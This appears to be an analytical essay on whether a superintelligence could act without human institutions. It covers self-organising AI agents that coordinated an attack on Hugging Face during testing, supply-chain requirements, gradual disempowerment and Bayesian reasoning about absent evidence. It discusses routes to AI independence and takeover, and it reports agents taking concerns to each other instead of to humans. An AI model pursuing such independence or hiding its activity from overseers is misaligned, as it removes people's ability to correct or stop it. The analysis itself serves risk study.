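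The agents' aims were bad, but they developed an elaborate social order within days. Some of its conventions spread much as human conventions do. One agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later another agent, which apparently hadn't seen the first mailbox, found the main list too crowded and had the same idea. The investigators paraphrased its reasoning as "Maybe I'll introduce a new convention". Other agents copied the design, and by 13 July over 19,000 messages had involved mailboxes.

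Agents also marked shared work with words such as HOLD, VETO and owner. In one case a shared file vanished and its owner didn't respond. A teammate checked how another agent had handled a similar situation, announced a countdown for objections, and then restored a copy. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Other agents ignored holds, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically, though one of them acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

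Some agents took on special roles. One called PHASEONE[big] received a file of notes from the agent that had started the board, and became a major coordinator. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments. It didn't try to run everything itself, and agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it.

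In the most striking cases, agents committed to experiments that would help the group but were likely to ruin their own chances. An agent called KAM1196A promised to run one, reasoning "We should obey collective", and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that the result would save hundreds of others and added "please honor commit". KAM1196A then seems to have run the experiment. Wijk and colleagues found that agents rarely tried to benefit from others' work without contributing. They believe the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone, partly because some members took such risks. This is a judgement, since they had no comparable agent working alone, but the behaviour they describe contrasts sharply with Moltbook.

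Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, calls what happened "self-transcendence". The agents created an order through many small exchanges, and the order then constrained them as if it came from outside. Similarly, a queue consists only of the people standing in it, yet each of them feels obliged to wait. Grinbaum argues that the order on the message board outlasted individual agents, contained different roles, and gave agents reasons to act that their original tasks did not. He thinks it was more than a statistical pattern, but less than a corporation because it lacked stable membership and a settled way of making decisions.

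He also warns that people turn such records into stories. Journalists wrote of a "swarm" and a "hive mind", although no agent proposed founding a society and even PHASEONE[big] was not the main coordinator of the attack. 1 Enoch similarly gives the fallen angels a single founding moment, when they swear an oath on Mount Hermon. A story with a collective villain may also distract readers from the people who designed and supervised the agents.

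Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. They found that these agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and may have exaggerated how well coordinated the group was. A researcher also told them that the agents in the group had been trained to collaborate in some situations, so the social order may have been less spontaneous than it looks, even though nobody had designed the board or its rules.

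### Do copies count as a society?

About 95% of the agents on the message board were copies of one internal OpenAI model. Each group in the naming game also ran on a single model. It is unclear whether such a group is a society or one AI talking to itself.

The copies were separate enough to need coordination. Each had its own task and memory, so it had to ask others for information, wait for answers and sometimes persuade them. KAM1196A and the agent that pressed it to keep its promise may well have been the same model, but they had different goals at that moment. The agents would not have needed signatures if they could have known one another's thoughts.

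Copies are less useful for catching mistakes, since they may all make the same ones. Genewein and colleagues suggest that human groups outperform individuals mainly because they can do many things at once and because they contain specialists who know different things. Copies can clearly do many things at once, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far a group of identical language models can provide the benefits of specialists. The naming game gives some reason for optimism, because identical agents with different memories behaved differently.

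Copies can also be more or less separate. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical AIs could directly share what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to their parameters. If they did this constantly and also pooled their memories, they would be more like one agent acting in many places.

A tightly connected group of AIs might need few institutions. In a large company, reports pass up through layers of managers because no director can talk to everyone, but an AI director could. Genewein and colleagues therefore think that AI groups could be much more centralised than human ones, though they also describe looser possibilities, such as automated companies and markets in which AIs buy and sell services. Institutions also help people with conflicting interests live together. Copies with the same goal would have fewer conflicts to settle, so a very capable group of them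 might have little that we would recognise as law or politics.

Whether copies count as a society also matters for the critics' argument. Critics can answer either way, but they have to give the same answer when they discuss the evidence and when they make the forecast. If a million copies are a society, a superintelligence made of copies would meet the demand that intelligence be social, even with no people in it. If they aren't, the naming game and the message board are poor evidence that AIs form societies, and a superintelligence made of copies would be much like the single mind that Evans and colleagues think almost certainly won't exist.

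### Needing a society and supplying one

People can draw two conclusions from these cases, and both could be true. One is that capable AI needs a society, so no superintelligence could exist outside every sociocultural framework. The other is that AIs can form their own society and so need not belong to ours.

The evidence that AI needs a society is weak. Kim and colleagues' models argued with themselves, and discussions on Moltbook did no better than single models. The message board is the best evidence that a group can achieve more than its members could separately. But a group may not be necessary, since one agent with more time, a better memory or better training might do the same work. Genewein and colleagues list cooperation among many AIs as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are larger models, new kinds of algorithm and self-improvement. Progress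 could come from all four together.

There is better evidence that AIs can form a society, or at least the beginnings of one. Agents on the message board went from isolation to roles, precedents and promises in about five days. Some of these practices outlasted the agents that began them. A later group found the board after 13 July and adopted the first group's practice of signing messages, a small example of the AI culture that Levy thought possible.

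Grinbaum points out that the agents had learned words such as "veto" and "commitment" from human texts and used them to build an order of their own. Like the castaway with a library, they had brought part of our society with them. Their society therefore depended on us to begin, though it may not need us to keep developing.

Their society was also fragile. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Activity on the message board soon fell. The agents ran on computers that other people owned and powered, and they did not have to grow, mine or repair anything. Most of them also had much the same goal. They pressured and reminded one another on the board, but they had nothing like a court. A harder test would be whether agents with opposing interests could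 make rules and enforce them against members who would gain by cheating.

Evans and colleagues insist that people will remain part of the institutions that AIs work in. They want these institutions to have clearly defined roles, as a court does, so that they can function whoever fills them. They also want some AIs to check others on behalf of governments. These proposals are sensible, but they don't show that people will stay involved. If an institution can function whoever fills its roles, AIs could in principle fill them all. AIs filled every role on the message board, and some agents that had concerns about what was happening raised them on the board instead of with a human.

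## Could a superintelligence act without human institutions?

The agents that organised themselves on OpenAI's message board in July 2026 could do nothing once the computers stopped running them. A superintelligence would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. To have large effects in the world, it would need energy, chips, money, labour and cooperation, which come from institutions: power companies, manufacturers, banks, employers and courts. An agent cut off from institutions would therefore be weak, however intelligent it was.

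This seems accurate for 2026. But it counts against a superintelligence acting independently only while human-run institutions remain the only suppliers.

### Power that belongs to groups

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace makes the historical case by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes this to other people's discoveries, and to banks, the internet and other arrangements that let strangers work together. Within one society, intelligence seems to make much less difference, since today's geniuses live more or less as other people do.

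Anthropologists make a similar point about culture, but Grace adds one about scale. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace therefore argues that anyone who expects an AI somewhat more intelligent than one person to make even better weapons by itself is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

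This argument has less force against a superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, since such a system has to outperform tens of thousands of experts. Grace accepts that a "society-scale entity" could achieve what societies achieve, and guesses that AIs will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. A company with enough chips could run a hundred thousand copies of an AI. But most of the people on the Manhattan Project built and ran the factories that produced uranium and plutonium, and copies of an AI could replace the project's physicists much more easily than those workers.

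A person's power also depends heavily on whether they have a job, a vote or high office, and people may choose not to give AIs any of these. Grace expects companies to sell what AIs produce and keep the proceeds, because an AI doesn't need wages to motivate it. An AI could then do a large share of the world's intellectual work without owning anything.

Patel (2026) reaches a similar view in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* by looking at powerful people. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. If intelligence were the ability to achieve goals in many areas, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, Patel argues that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, although having many people like him helped Britain build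 an empire. Patel expects automated firms to win by ordinary competition and doubts that a single AI will outthink everyone else.

A reader replied that physicists don't run the world because few of them also understand people and organisations. One AI could understand all of these and run as thousands of cooperating copies. This is a good reason not to infer an AI's prospects from those of physicists. But the copies would still need either people who accept their authority or machines that could do the physical work.

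### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, draw a general distinction between capability and power. Capability is what a system can do when tested, and power is its ability to change the world around it. They think people who worry about superintelligence often infer power from capability.

Many steps lie between a new AI capability and its effects on society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Someone has to turn a new method into a reliable product, people have to learn to use it, and then organisations, laws and habits have to change. Each step can only happen so fast. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century,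 although the drawbacks of keeping it are plain.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't expect recursive self-improvement to produce a superintelligence. The limits they have in mind, such as licensing laws, are outside the AI, so improving its own design wouldn't change them. In 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere close to such self-improvement. That view is hard to maintain after METR's assessment of Anthropic, but their main argument doesn't depend on it.

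It is less clear how long those limits will last. In their original essay, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. Elsewhere they write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to it, and that their view is as much a prescription as a prediction. Limits that depend on people maintaining them can disappear if people stop doing so. They also argue that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were only being tested.

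A philosophical version of the distinction treats an agent's surroundings as part of its intelligence. Jaegle (2022) and a co-author argue that the ability to perform tasks belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include tools, language and other agents. An agent's performance generally will not carry over to a different context. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI that excels inside a company would excel alone, but it leaves open whether an AI could build a context that suited it.

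Glen Weyl goes further and treats institutions themselves as superintelligences, including corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. One example, from a talk covered by the Harvard Gazette, is kaizen, the Japanese system of continuous improvement. Managers could not teach every worker on a production line everything about making a car, so they chose the most helpful information about the wider process, and workers used it to improve their own steps.

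These examples show that a well-organised group can be far more capable than its members, but not that organising people is the only way to get such capability. Weyl warns that separating digital systems from people makes them less useful, and also dangerous, because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable. That is different from claiming that AI can't exist apart from people. The loss of usefulness gives companies a reason to keep people involved, but only as long as involving them makes the product better.

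If corporations are superintelligences, then we have already survived some, which Grace treats as a reason to doubt the usual argument for AI risk. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any corporation, so we should look there for the largest dangers. But governments, like corporations, have so far needed people to carry out their orders, and an automated organisation might not.

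### A decisive strategic advantage

The best-known case that a superintelligence could act without human institutions is in Bostrom's 2014 book. He argued that one project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. If AI improved very quickly, the leading project might gain this advantage before its rivals could catch up. An AI with such a lead wouldn't need the consent of any government or company.

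The nearest precedent gives doubtful support to the idea that a technical lead would bring control. Only the United States had nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, and it did not use them to take control of the world. Its leaders had to consider allies, voters and moral objections, and they could not have occupied a continent with a few bombs. An AI might have fewer scruples and a larger technical lead, but it too would need a way to turn that lead into control of people and territory.

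Bostrom imagined the AI beginning within a society. His list of the abilities that would matter most includes economic productivity, which requires customers, and social manipulation, which requires people to manipulate. One could therefore reply to the argument from institutions that an AI could get what it needs by trade, employment or persuasion.

Trade and employment are the more plausible routes because they benefit both sides. An AI whose software or designs were worth billions could pay for electricity and hire people to do physical work. At present the money would go to its owner, as Grace expects, so the AI would need either an owner who followed its advice on spending or a change in the law.

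Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They may be right, but most cooperation doesn't require this. An electrician who repairs a transformer for good pay is acting in her own interest, whoever is paying. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, writing in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, considered whether an AI might manipulate people into building power plants for it. They proposed teaching people to recognise manipulation, much as firms teach staff to spot fraudulent emails. That would help against deception, but not against an AI that made honest job offers.

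All these routes depend on institutions, so an AI that grew rich by trade might be extremely powerful but would not act independently unless it used its wealth to replace its suppliers.

### What a data centre needs

An AI acting without human institutions would have to replace much of what they provide to a large data centre. Suppose it runs for six years in one that draws a steady gigawatt.

At that rate the data centre uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year. All the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's overview *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), so this one alone would need nearly 2% as much. The agency expected the total to reach 950 TWh by 2030, and in November 2026 it put the figure at about 1,000 TWh.

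A developer who can't wait for a grid connection can generate power on site. But because the load varies and generators need backup, the IEA calculates that the gas plants must have 30 to 70% more capacity than the demand. Our data centre would need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of gas capacity. Gas turbines are scarce because orders rose by 70% in 2025. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced chip packaging as bottlenecks, with delays measured in years.

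Chips wear out too. If each one, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws two kilowatts, the data centre holds about 500,000 chips. If they last six years, the middle of AI Impacts' range, the operator has to replace about 83,000 a year, or nearly 230 a day. The replacements need high-bandwidth memory, which the IEA expects to remain in short supply until at least the end of 2027.

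Other faults need attention every day. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, unexpected problems, mostly with hardware, interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, our data centre would have more than 200 interruptions a day. Software handled nearly all of Meta's restarts, but it can't replace a broken board. Cooling failures also need quick repair, because by 2027 a single rack of servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

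Someone also has to pay for the data centres. Five technology companies made more than $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise another 75% in 2026, to over $700 billion. The companies can no longer fund data centres entirely from their own money, so growth depends on lenders and investors as well as engineers.

| Need | What machines already do | What people still do in 2026 | What automation would have to achieve |
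|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Monitor the grid and predict faults | Produce fuel, build plants and lines, repair damage | Robots that can build, supply and repair a power system |
| Replacement chips | Move silicon wafers around factories and carry out many steps | Build factories, maintain the machines, supply pure materials | Every step from the mine to the finished chip, including making the machines that make chips |
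| Memory | Much the same as for other chips | Build and run separate specialised factories | A second chain of the same kind |
| Repairs | Detect faults and restart work elsewhere | Replace boards, cables, pumps and fans | Robots that can do any repair, including repairs to robots |
| Money and permission | Make payments and draft applications | Invest, own, sign contracts and grant permits | Legal standing for AIs, or a supply chain that runs without contracts |

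These needs would become urgent at different speeds. Without electricity, the data centre stops as soon as any backup power runs out. Without repairs, it loses capacity over weeks and months. If only the supply of new chips ended, and the existing chips were of evenly mixed ages, a sixth would fail each year and half would still work after three years. A power company could therefore shut down an AI quickly by cutting off its supply, while a chip maker could only weaken it over years. An AI that could supply its own power for a month would still be far from independent, because it would need repairs and new chips.

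Richards and colleagues give a similar list, from mining and global shipping to laying internet cables, and argue that a superintelligence could regard people as unnecessary only once all of this work ran without them. They think this unlikely for the foreseeable future, partly because robots improve more slowly than software. Each major step towards full automation would also give people a chance to intervene.

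The steps are reassuringly large and visible, since no company could automate the world's copper mines without anyone noticing. But people who notice may not intervene, because each step would probably be profitable and look harmless by itself. A mine owner who replaces the last drivers with machines saves money and has no particular reason to think about what will become possible once the last chip factory is automated.

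An AI may also need less than the full list to be independent, because the list covers what it takes to maintain the most advanced computing in the world. An AI that accepted slower chips, or needed fewer of them, could manage with a simpler supply chain. That supply chain would still require mining, refining, building and repair, and in 2026 machines cannot do all of that without people.

### Using institutions and obeying them

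An AI can depend on institutions without being under their control, just as a counterfeiter depends on a currency. For example, when a company's AI agent buys electricity, the market's rules control it only if someone notices when it breaks them and can respond in a way that changes its behavior.

A person who breaks the rules can be fined, dismissed, imprisoned or disgraced. The law can't imprison an AI, and a fine falls on its owner. Present law therefore governs AI mostly through companies, much as it governs dogs through their owners. This works when the owner can correct or switch off the system and has a reason to do so. If the owner profits from the system's misconduct, the penalty has to exceed the profit.

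An AI's dependence on institutions gives them some leverage, since they can refuse to deal with it if it breaks the rules. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish an AI's capability from its autonomy, its access to the outside world and its persistence over time. Institutions control much of that access through accounts, contracts and permits, and they can withdraw it no matter how capable the AI is.

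An institution has less leverage over an AI it depends on. A power company that earned half its income from one data centre would hesitate to disconnect it, and a government that relied on AI to run its tax system might tolerate behaviour it would otherwise stop. A supplier's threat to cut off an AI is also weak if another supplier would replace it. An AI might then obey the rules that suited it and ignore others, as powerful companies sometimes do.

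### Institutions that no longer need people

So far, people's protection has depended on AI's need for institutions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence while the institutions keep operating. They say this could happen without a sudden jump in capability, a coordinated plan by AIs or a decisive strategic advantage.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the reasons why economies and governments serve people at all. One is that people can vote, strike and choose what to buy. Another is that economies and governments depend on people's work, which they think matters more than most people realise because nobody has seen an economy without it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. A café sells coffee to people who can pay for it, and most of them can pay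 because someone needs their labour. If AI did the work instead, most people would lose their main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to cater to them.

States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They need less tax from their citizens, and can keep the elite and the army loyal by distributing the money. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might become similarly unresponsive to its citizens. It could also depend on them even less by automating its police and army, whose members can now refuse an order. If it paid everyone an income to make up for lost wages, people would depend on the state more than before.

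Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push everyone to hand decisions to AIs. A firm that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that did not, and a country that insisted on them would fear falling behind its rivals. People might grow richer for a time and still lose influence. In the worst case, AIs would outbid them for land and energy, and they would struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looked prosperous.

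The comparison with oil states isn't exact, because oil revenue doesn't determine how a state treats its citizens. Some oil states treat them well and others badly, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. But even an oil state needs human soldiers, officials and engineers, so it is a mild version of what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Their argument exposes a gap in the claim that AI's dependence on institutions protects people. That protection requires AI to need institutions and institutions to need people. A data centre needs a power company, but the power company needs staff only until machines can do their jobs. After that, people could have no leverage over an AI even if it never became independent in action and still relied on markets, contracts and power companies as much as any firm does today. If AIs valued human ways of thinking, as Levy hopes, people might have some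 role, but not necessarily any power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out politics. In them, feedback always makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people act on what they expect. If a bank's customers believe it will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. In the same way, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off mass movements, bans or conflict before the AI exists. Jedlička calls such a disruption a "social singularity".

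Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Still, Jedlička is right that they give resistance little attention. The IEA reports that communities are already resisting data centres and that public acceptance is a growing problem for developers.

People can strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders while institutions still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, but they will have less leverage once machines fill those roles. Jedlička's mechanism could therefore prevent the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear if people react early enough, though conflict could also push governments to automate faster.

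People can hand work to AI without losing control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A city that lets an AI run its power grid is still in charge if its engineers could take over next week. But Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills for work that machines seem likely to take over, even before the machines can do it. If nobody trains as a grid engineer for thirty years, the city may still have the legal right to take back control but nobody able to run the grid.

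## How should missing evidence be weighed?

Nobody has seen a superintelligence, let alone one that manages without a society. Critics treat this as a reason for doubt. Their opponents often reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which is wrong if taken literally.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of a cabin in the snow. A visiting bear would probably have left tracks, so finding none is evidence that no bear came. This inference works only if somebody looked for tracks, and it fails if a friend at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, because the snow would then look the same whether or not a bear had come.

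Stephens's argument doesn't establish how far missing evidence should change our beliefs. That depends on how likely we were to find something. Palaeontologists long thought that a fish called the coelacanth had died out in the Cretaceous period, because they knew of no later fossils. In 1938 someone caught a live one off South Africa, as Brewer recounts in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*. Fossils form so rarely that the lack of later ones had been weak evidence of extinction.

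### Putting numbers on an absence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let p be the probability of a hypothesis H before we look, and q the chance of seeing nothing by now even if H is true. If H is false, suppose that we would certainly see nothing. Then

$$P(H \mid \text{nothing seen}) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1 - p)}$$

Let H be the claim that a superintelligence able to function without society will exist by 2050, with a starting probability of 10%. All figures here are illustrative.

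| Chance of seeing nothing by 2026 if H is true | Probability of H after seeing nothing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 95% | About 9.5% |
| 50% | About 5.3% |
| 5% | About 0.6% |

Someone who thinks the first signs would appear only in the 2040s might put the chance of having seen none by now at 95%, so their absence would hardly change that person's mind. Someone who thinks machines would already be taking over mines and power stations might put it at 50%, and their confidence should fall by almost half. Two people can therefore agree about what has happened so far and still disagree about how much it should change their minds.

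If a hypothesis gives us no reason to expect evidence by now, the lack of evidence doesn't count against it, but observation can't support it either. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a related complaint that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, offers no theory that data could prove false. Some claims about superintelligence may be untestable until one exists. Until then, those claims have to be supported by argument, and a reader who finds the argument weak has no measurements to consult instead.

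### Sixty years after Good

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) makes the fullest recent argument from absence. El Louadi writes that sixty years after I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion, the record contains "exactly zero instances" of it, and that this calls for a Bayesian update towards scepticism about near-term catastrophe.

Most of those sixty years should count for very little. No machine in 1985 could do AI research, so nobody would have seen self-improvement that year even if Good was entirely right. The hypothesis has been properly testable only since AI became able to help with research.

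El Louadi does have evidence from recent years. Self-improvement experiments made modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and people came up with every major change in the design of AI models between 2023 and 2025. The evidence that research was getting more expensive is weaker, because it rests on a misleading comparison. Annual spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6, but gains have to shrink as models approach full marks.

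A more serious problem is with a graph in the paper that shows AI improving smoothly since 2012, with no sign of a sudden acceleration. El Louadi used a known scaling law to predict performance from the growth in computing power used for training, rather than plotting measured performance. The line would have looked the same if AI had begun to find better algorithms by itself, so its smoothness isn't evidence against self-improvement.

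Companies can also hide evidence. They often keep their strongest models internal, and El Louadi relied on published reports. METR used Anthropic's internal records to help estimate a speed-up that began around October 2025, just after El Louadi's data end.

If METR is right, the claim that nobody had observed any acceleration is out of date. El Louadi conceded that data up to 2025 could not rule out a later acceleration. The paper also said that nobody had observed autonomous strategic awareness in AI. That claim is harder to defend after hundreds of agents organised an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. But El Louadi's main claim, that no AI had shown sustained, open-ended improvement without people, still holds.

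Arguments from absence can be useful even when they are weak. Brewer's example is a dispute among geologists about when plate tectonics began. Blueschist, a rock that many think forms only when one plate slides under another, is missing from the geological record before about a billion years ago. The geologist Robert Stern infers that the present episode of plate tectonics began after that. Others reply that erosion destroyed the older blueschist, or that a hotter Earth recycled it. Brewer thinks the absence deserves attention because each side now has to state its assumptions and test them.

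That is a good reason to investigate, but not in itself a reason to believe Stern. El Louadi's paper also helps, because it names things to look for. One is a leading model that proposes, tests and deploys a new kind of architecture that its makers had not supplied. If that happened repeatedly, El Louadi's case would lose one of its main supports.

### From faster research to independence

METR's findings should make self-improvement seem more likely, but they say much less about whether AI could do without society. Suppose, for illustration, that they raise the probability of AI improving itself to superintelligence from 20% to 40%. Suppose also that AI has a 5% chance of becoming independent of society by 2050 if this happens, and a 3% chance if it doesn't, since machines might take over the necessary work gradually. The overall probability of independence before the findings is

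$$0.20 \times 0.05 + 0.80 \times 0.03 = 3.4\%$$

and afterwards it is

$$0.40 \times 0.05 + 0.60 \times 0.03 = 3.8\%$$

The chance of self-improvement has doubled, while the chance of independence has hardly moved.

This result depends on the 5% and the 3% being close together. Someone who expects a superintelligence to automate factories quickly might replace the 5% with 25%. The same findings would then raise the probability of independence from 7.4% to 11.8%.

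We can't tell from METR's data which of these people is right. The data come from a company that buys its chips and electricity, and they would look much the same whether or not AI could ever learn to make its own chips and electricity. Better evidence would come from physical work, for example if robots kept a large data centre running for a year without human help, or if a chip factory operated with no staff. Neither has happened, but few people expected either by 2026, so this is only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

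### Who has to prove what?

Besides objecting to the growth that an intelligence explosion would need, Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence for it. So it is not enough to show that explosive growth is physically possible, that the evidence fails to rule it out, or that a few considerations suggest it. Its advocates need "many excellent reasons", and until they have them Thorstad thinks we should give the hypothesis little credence.

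His conclusion follows if his starting point is right. If a claim starts with a probability of one in a thousand, an observation that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises that probability to only about 1%. The same observation would raise a starting probability of 10% to about 53%. A strong claim that starts with a very low probability therefore still needs almost all of its support, even if it has not been ruled out.

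But the starting probability also needs a defence. In a comment on the forum *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, a reader pointed to research suggesting that world economic growth has accelerated over the very long run. If so, the claim that this pattern will roughly continue doesn't seem extraordinary. The reader accepted that continued acceleration wouldn't by itself imply an intelligence explosion, but thought a large rise in intelligence would be unsurprising in an economy growing that fast.

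How extraordinary a claim seems thus depends on what we compare it with. Explosive growth looks bizarre compared with the history of most technologies, but less so compared with all of economic history. Thorstad can answer that accelerating growth can slow, as world population growth did. Even if the economic trend continues, that growth has always happened within societies, with more people and more trade. The trend makes rapid progress in AI easier to believe, but it doesn't support the idea that a machine could progress outside a society.

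Another reply defends a more modest claim. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, distinguish weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis. They argue that the weak version is supported by much better arguments, faces weaker objections, and would be nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, with a model of when the growth it predicts could occur. The talk abstract *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but says it is credible that self-improvement could change AI enough to affect safety within a short time.

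This is a sensible answer to Thorstad, because a more modest claim usually starts with a higher probability. However, evidence for the modest claim can't then count as support for the extreme one. For example, evidence that AI research may speed up threefold doesn't show that a machine will soon outgrow civilisation.

### Acting on a small chance

Severe risks can deserve attention even when they are unlikely. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes" is enough to make the stakes high on average. Inconclusive evidence for a dangerous future is therefore not enough reason to ignore the danger.

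People already act on far smaller risks. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill point out that cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that nobody calls wearing a helmet fanatical. They suggest that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending might have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. If the catastrophe would otherwise kill everyone, a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing it would save an expected 80,000 of the eight billion people now alive, at $12,500 each, without counting future generations.

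Thorstad quotes both arguments in a blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), and objects that someone still has to justify the 1%. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes. His example is the "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he says he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Countless stories about the far future contradict one another, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. And if an argument needs three claims, each with a 1% chance given the ones before, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

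Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that he had been explaining how expected value works and that his numbers were only illustrations. He complained that Thorstad's published paper had called the case for a hypothesis "inconclusive" as if that were enough to dismiss it. He also thinks the carols are far less credible than the hypothesis they were arguing about, that humanity faces unusually high risks now but will be much safer later.

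Both are partly right. A decision requires at least a rough probability, and "inconclusive" doesn't provide one. But a chance described as small could be far below 1%. If the billion dollars had only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe, it would save eight people on average, at $125 million each, and there would be much better ways to spend it.

How likely a danger has to be before we act also depends on how much we would give up by acting. Tracking which parts of the chip supply chain still need people would take little effort, so it would be worth doing even if an independent AI were very unlikely. Stopping all AI development would mean giving up a lot, so it would need a higher probability or another justification. In either case, precaution is a reason to act, but it isn't evidence that the danger is more likely.

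### What researchers have looked for

Stephens's condition that somebody must have looked is a problem for the academic literature. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, selected from 233 search results. Almost none discussed the material, institutional or economic conditions that AI depends on, such as chips, investment and political support. Most treated AI as a self-contained agent whose abilities keep growing. Thorstad, who discusses bottlenecks, was one of the few exceptions.

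The review covers only English-language papers from two databases, searched in September 2024. It therefore leaves out the blogs and books where much of the debate happens, as well as recent work such as that of Kulveit and colleagues, which is almost entirely about institutions. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their sources don't cover every view in the field, and that critics seem to publish elsewhere.

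The review concludes that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible paths that policymakers should prioritise. The omissions alone don't justify that conclusion. A forecaster who overlooks the need for factories has made a poor argument, but a poor argument for a claim leaves the claim about as probable as it was before. If many able people had searched hard for a good argument and found none, that would be some evidence against the claim, but the review suggests that few of them had examined what AI needs from society.

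Bareis and colleagues also distrust the many papers that calculate the probability or date of a catastrophe. They think numbers make speculation look objective and make its authors look like "experts". This is a fair warning, but leaving the numbers out can hide a disagreement. If two people both call something "unlikely", one may mean 20% and the other one in a million, and they would want very different policies.

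### Asking the experts

Such numbers often come from surveys of AI researchers. Several papers in the review cite a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which researchers on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. Thorstad cites another, in which leading researchers typically gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070.

In late 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022.

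Even the 2023 survey came before the advances of 2026, so its forecast dates may now be too late. As with other surveys, people who care about the subject may also have been more willing to respond. AI researchers know about algorithms and training, but that is only part of judging whether an AI could be independent of society. The people who build and run chip factories are best placed to judge how soon one could run without staff, and these surveys didn't include them.
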